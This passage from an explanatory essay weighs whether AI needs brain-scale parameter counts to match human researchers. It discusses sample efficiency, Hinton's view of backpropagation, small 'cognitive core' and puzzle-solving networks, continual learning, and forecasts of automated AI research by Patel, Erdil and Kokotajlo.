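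Gwern replies in the discussion that the formula describes one way of training, which developers chose to save compute rather than text, and that other methods can use text more efficiently. Gwern cites Kim and colleagues (2025) and a project called NanoGPT Slowrun, which get more out of limited text by using more parameters, stronger penalties against memorization and many passes through the same data. According to Gwern, such work routinely makes models about ten times as efficient with text. That would close only one of the four or five orders of magnitude between models and people.

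The formula also sets a target that people don't meet. Gwern notes that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than a person does. People do research with a loss far above 1.878, so the amount of text a model needs to reach 1.878 may be a poor guide to what it needs to learn a new field.

### Prior knowledge and better methods

People rarely learn anything from scratch, which makes many comparisons with AI unfair. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game, so that a ladder or a monster no longer looked like one. People finished the original game in under two minutes but took more than 20 when the main visual cues were hidden. Much of their speed in the original game came from knowing what ladders and monsters are.

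Changes in method have also produced large gains without a brain-sized network. EfficientZero V2 learns to play video games by building an internal model of each game and using it to plan ahead. After two hours of play per game, its average score across a set of Atari games beat the human benchmark, though it did badly at some games that require long exploration. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write documents related to those it had already seen, then added the new documents to the training text. For models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, this produced up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

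*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* still treats size as part of the explanation for the gap. Evolution could add synapses but couldn't make a lifetime much longer, so there was selection pressure for a very large network that learns from little data. According to the post, most further gains will probably also require more computation per example, for planning, replaying past experience or generating practice material. A developer could provide that computation without adding parameters.

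The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this account of the brain is coherent but wrong. He points out that brains keep learning, plan with internal models and have circuits that look nothing like a transformer's layers. He guesses that the right algorithm could reach human level on a single gaming graphics card, including its training. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory holds at most 64 billion parameters at 4 bits each, nearly 5,000 times fewer than Cotra's estimate. Nobody has built such an algorithm, so this guess is no better tested than Gwern's.

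### More knowledge in fewer connections

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the brain's size. In an interview that Digital Scholarship reprints, he said that the largest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot knows far more than a person. He took this as a sign that AI has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections.

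That way is backpropagation, the backward pass used in training. A synapse probably has no access to such exact information about errors elsewhere in the brain. On a panel at CBMM, a centre at MIT that studies brains and machines, Hinton said that digital systems trained this way may be a better form of intelligence, which couldn't evolve because it uses so much energy. Consistent with this view, Gwern notes that every biologically plausible learning rule proposed so far has performed no better than backpropagation in artificial networks, and usually worse. But those rules had to work within the limits of living cells, and the brain's real rule is still unknown.

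Hinton's comparison is good evidence that a parameter can store more than a synapse typically does, but poor evidence about learning from few examples, because the chatbot has had far more examples than a person has.

Gwern thinks the dense packing that Hinton admires may hold models back, because memorizing too much gets in the way of abstraction. Gwern's human examples are savants, who have extraordinary memories but often struggle with abstract ideas. Among about 100 well-described cases, the highest IQ was 114. This is weak support, since many savants have brain injuries or other conditions that could cause both the memory and the trouble with abstraction.

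### A small reasoning core

If most of a model's parameters store facts, a much smaller model might be able to reason just as well and look the facts up. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls such a model a "cognitive core". *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes him describing it as a model with a few billion parameters that gives up as much encyclopedic knowledge as possible in exchange for ability. *A Technique of Pure Reason* proposed much the same thing a few weeks earlier, with tools supplying whatever the model lacked.

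A core of this size would still hold several times as much information as Landauer estimated an adult remembers. Such a model can also answer some graduate-level science questions when it reasons at length, as Qwen3's 4-billion-parameter version does.

Far smaller networks can solve some reasoning puzzles. In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau describes a network with 7 million parameters that improves its answer by running the same few layers repeatedly. It solved 87% of very hard Sudoku puzzles in a test after training on 1,000 examples and shuffled copies of them. On ARC-AGI-1, which requires working out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids, a version of the network scored 45%, higher than many large language models of the time. It scored 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

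These tasks are extremely narrow. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle, so the one that solves Sudoku can't solve mazes, and none of them can read a sentence. Each network receives the whole problem as a small grid and fills in a second grid with the answer. The results show that some kinds of step-by-step reasoning need very few parameters, but a researcher also has to turn a vague question into a solvable problem.

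Goedecke argues that general reasoning may need a large model. Anthropic's research into the internals of its models found that a small model asked about dogs had a recognizable pattern for "dog", while a larger one also had patterns for broader ideas such as "animal" and "pet". If good reasoning depends on such broad ideas, and they don't fit into a small network, a small core that reasons well may be impossible. Goedecke also suggests that a model may need to remember examples of a technique to use it. A search engine wouldn't help a model that couldn't identify which technique to search for.

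Goedecke's objection is a good reason to doubt that a few billion parameters are enough for research. But it doesn't support the claim that 3×10^14 are necessary, because a model with a trillion parameters already has hundreds of times as many parameters as Karpathy's core.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning means improving through use and keeping the improvement. New employees do this over months of work, but a model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. The model can use information in the text it is given, such as the rules of an unfamiliar programming tool, but it loses that information when the session ends unless someone saves notes for the next one.

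Size alone doesn't let a model keep what it learns while working. A model with 10^14 fixed parameters would retain nothing from a day's work, the same as one with 10^9. Keeping that learning requires a method for changing the parameters or storing it elsewhere.

One method of continual learning is dynamic evaluation, which keeps training the model on each new text as it processes it. Gwern reports that this can make a small model perform like a much larger one, or like one with far more relevant text in its context window. Gwern therefore sees model size, context length and learning during use as partial substitutes for one another. If that holds for research, better continual learning would reduce the model size needed.

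This kind of learning is also more expensive with larger models, because they take more arithmetic to train and more memory to store. If every user's copy of Kimi K3 learned different things, each copy would need its own 1.4 terabytes of parameters, whereas thousands of users can now share one set. Developers can avoid most of this extra storage by saving only a small set of changes for each user, but that may not be enough to hold what a person learns in a year on the job.

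The remaining difficulty is deciding what to learn from experience when there are no correct answers to check against. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that a model would have to learn how its surroundings respond, practise in situations it imagines, and compress what it learned from recent text into its parameters. Researchers have done the first two in video games, but nobody has shown that they work across the range of tasks language models do.

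Data matters too, and so far developers have found it easier to add more. Mowshowitz's summary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the difference between human and model learning is a puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He places a model's learning from text in its context somewhere between human short-term and long-term learning. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes researchers who disagreed strongly enough to leave large AI companies and are now building alternatives. They blame the design of language models or the way the models learn. None of these explanations requires a model with as many parameters as a brain has synapses.

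### Forecasts of full automation

Patel has long argued that poor learning on the job limits what AI can do, but he now expects rapid automation anyway. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

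The main reason was mathematics. Patel accepts that AI has shown little ability to ask profound new questions, but points out that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He thinks AI research depends on it even less, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works, which it can test. Patel also cites METR's findings at Anthropic and a sharp rise in the use of agents at OpenAI, where usage among the top tenth of researchers rose from about $1,000 a day each to over $7,000 in one summer.

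This argument depends on how much of AI research consists of well-defined problems with quick tests, not on model size. The models' poor scores at judging research proposals are a reason to doubt that nearly all of it does. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still calls it wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all office work. But he expects automated AI researchers to solve the learning problem, so today's models wouldn't have to learn like people to start the process.

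Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, expects full automation to take longer. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate published on 27 November, gives his median date as 2040. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, put it above 50%.

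Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks it can, and expects weaknesses such as needing so much data to disappear quickly once AI research is automated. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident that this feedback loop would last long. More computing power could be used for more experiments or more copies instead of larger models, so a later forecast doesn't imply that research needs a brain-sized model.

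Patel's "couple of years" refers to matching the best AI researchers, while Erdil's 2040 refers to full automation, so their forecasts are closer than the dates suggest. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

At least one forecast does rest on size. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects human-level AI to emerge somewhere between ten trillion and a quadrillion parameters as language models grow, even without a new way of learning. The commenter thinks data centres will be able to handle quadrillion-parameter models within three to five years, but expects the resulting AI to learn deep skills slowly unless someone also finds a better method. The range includes brain scale, but its lower end is about the largest size anyone has attributed to today's models,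 so the forecast allows for human-level AI with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses.
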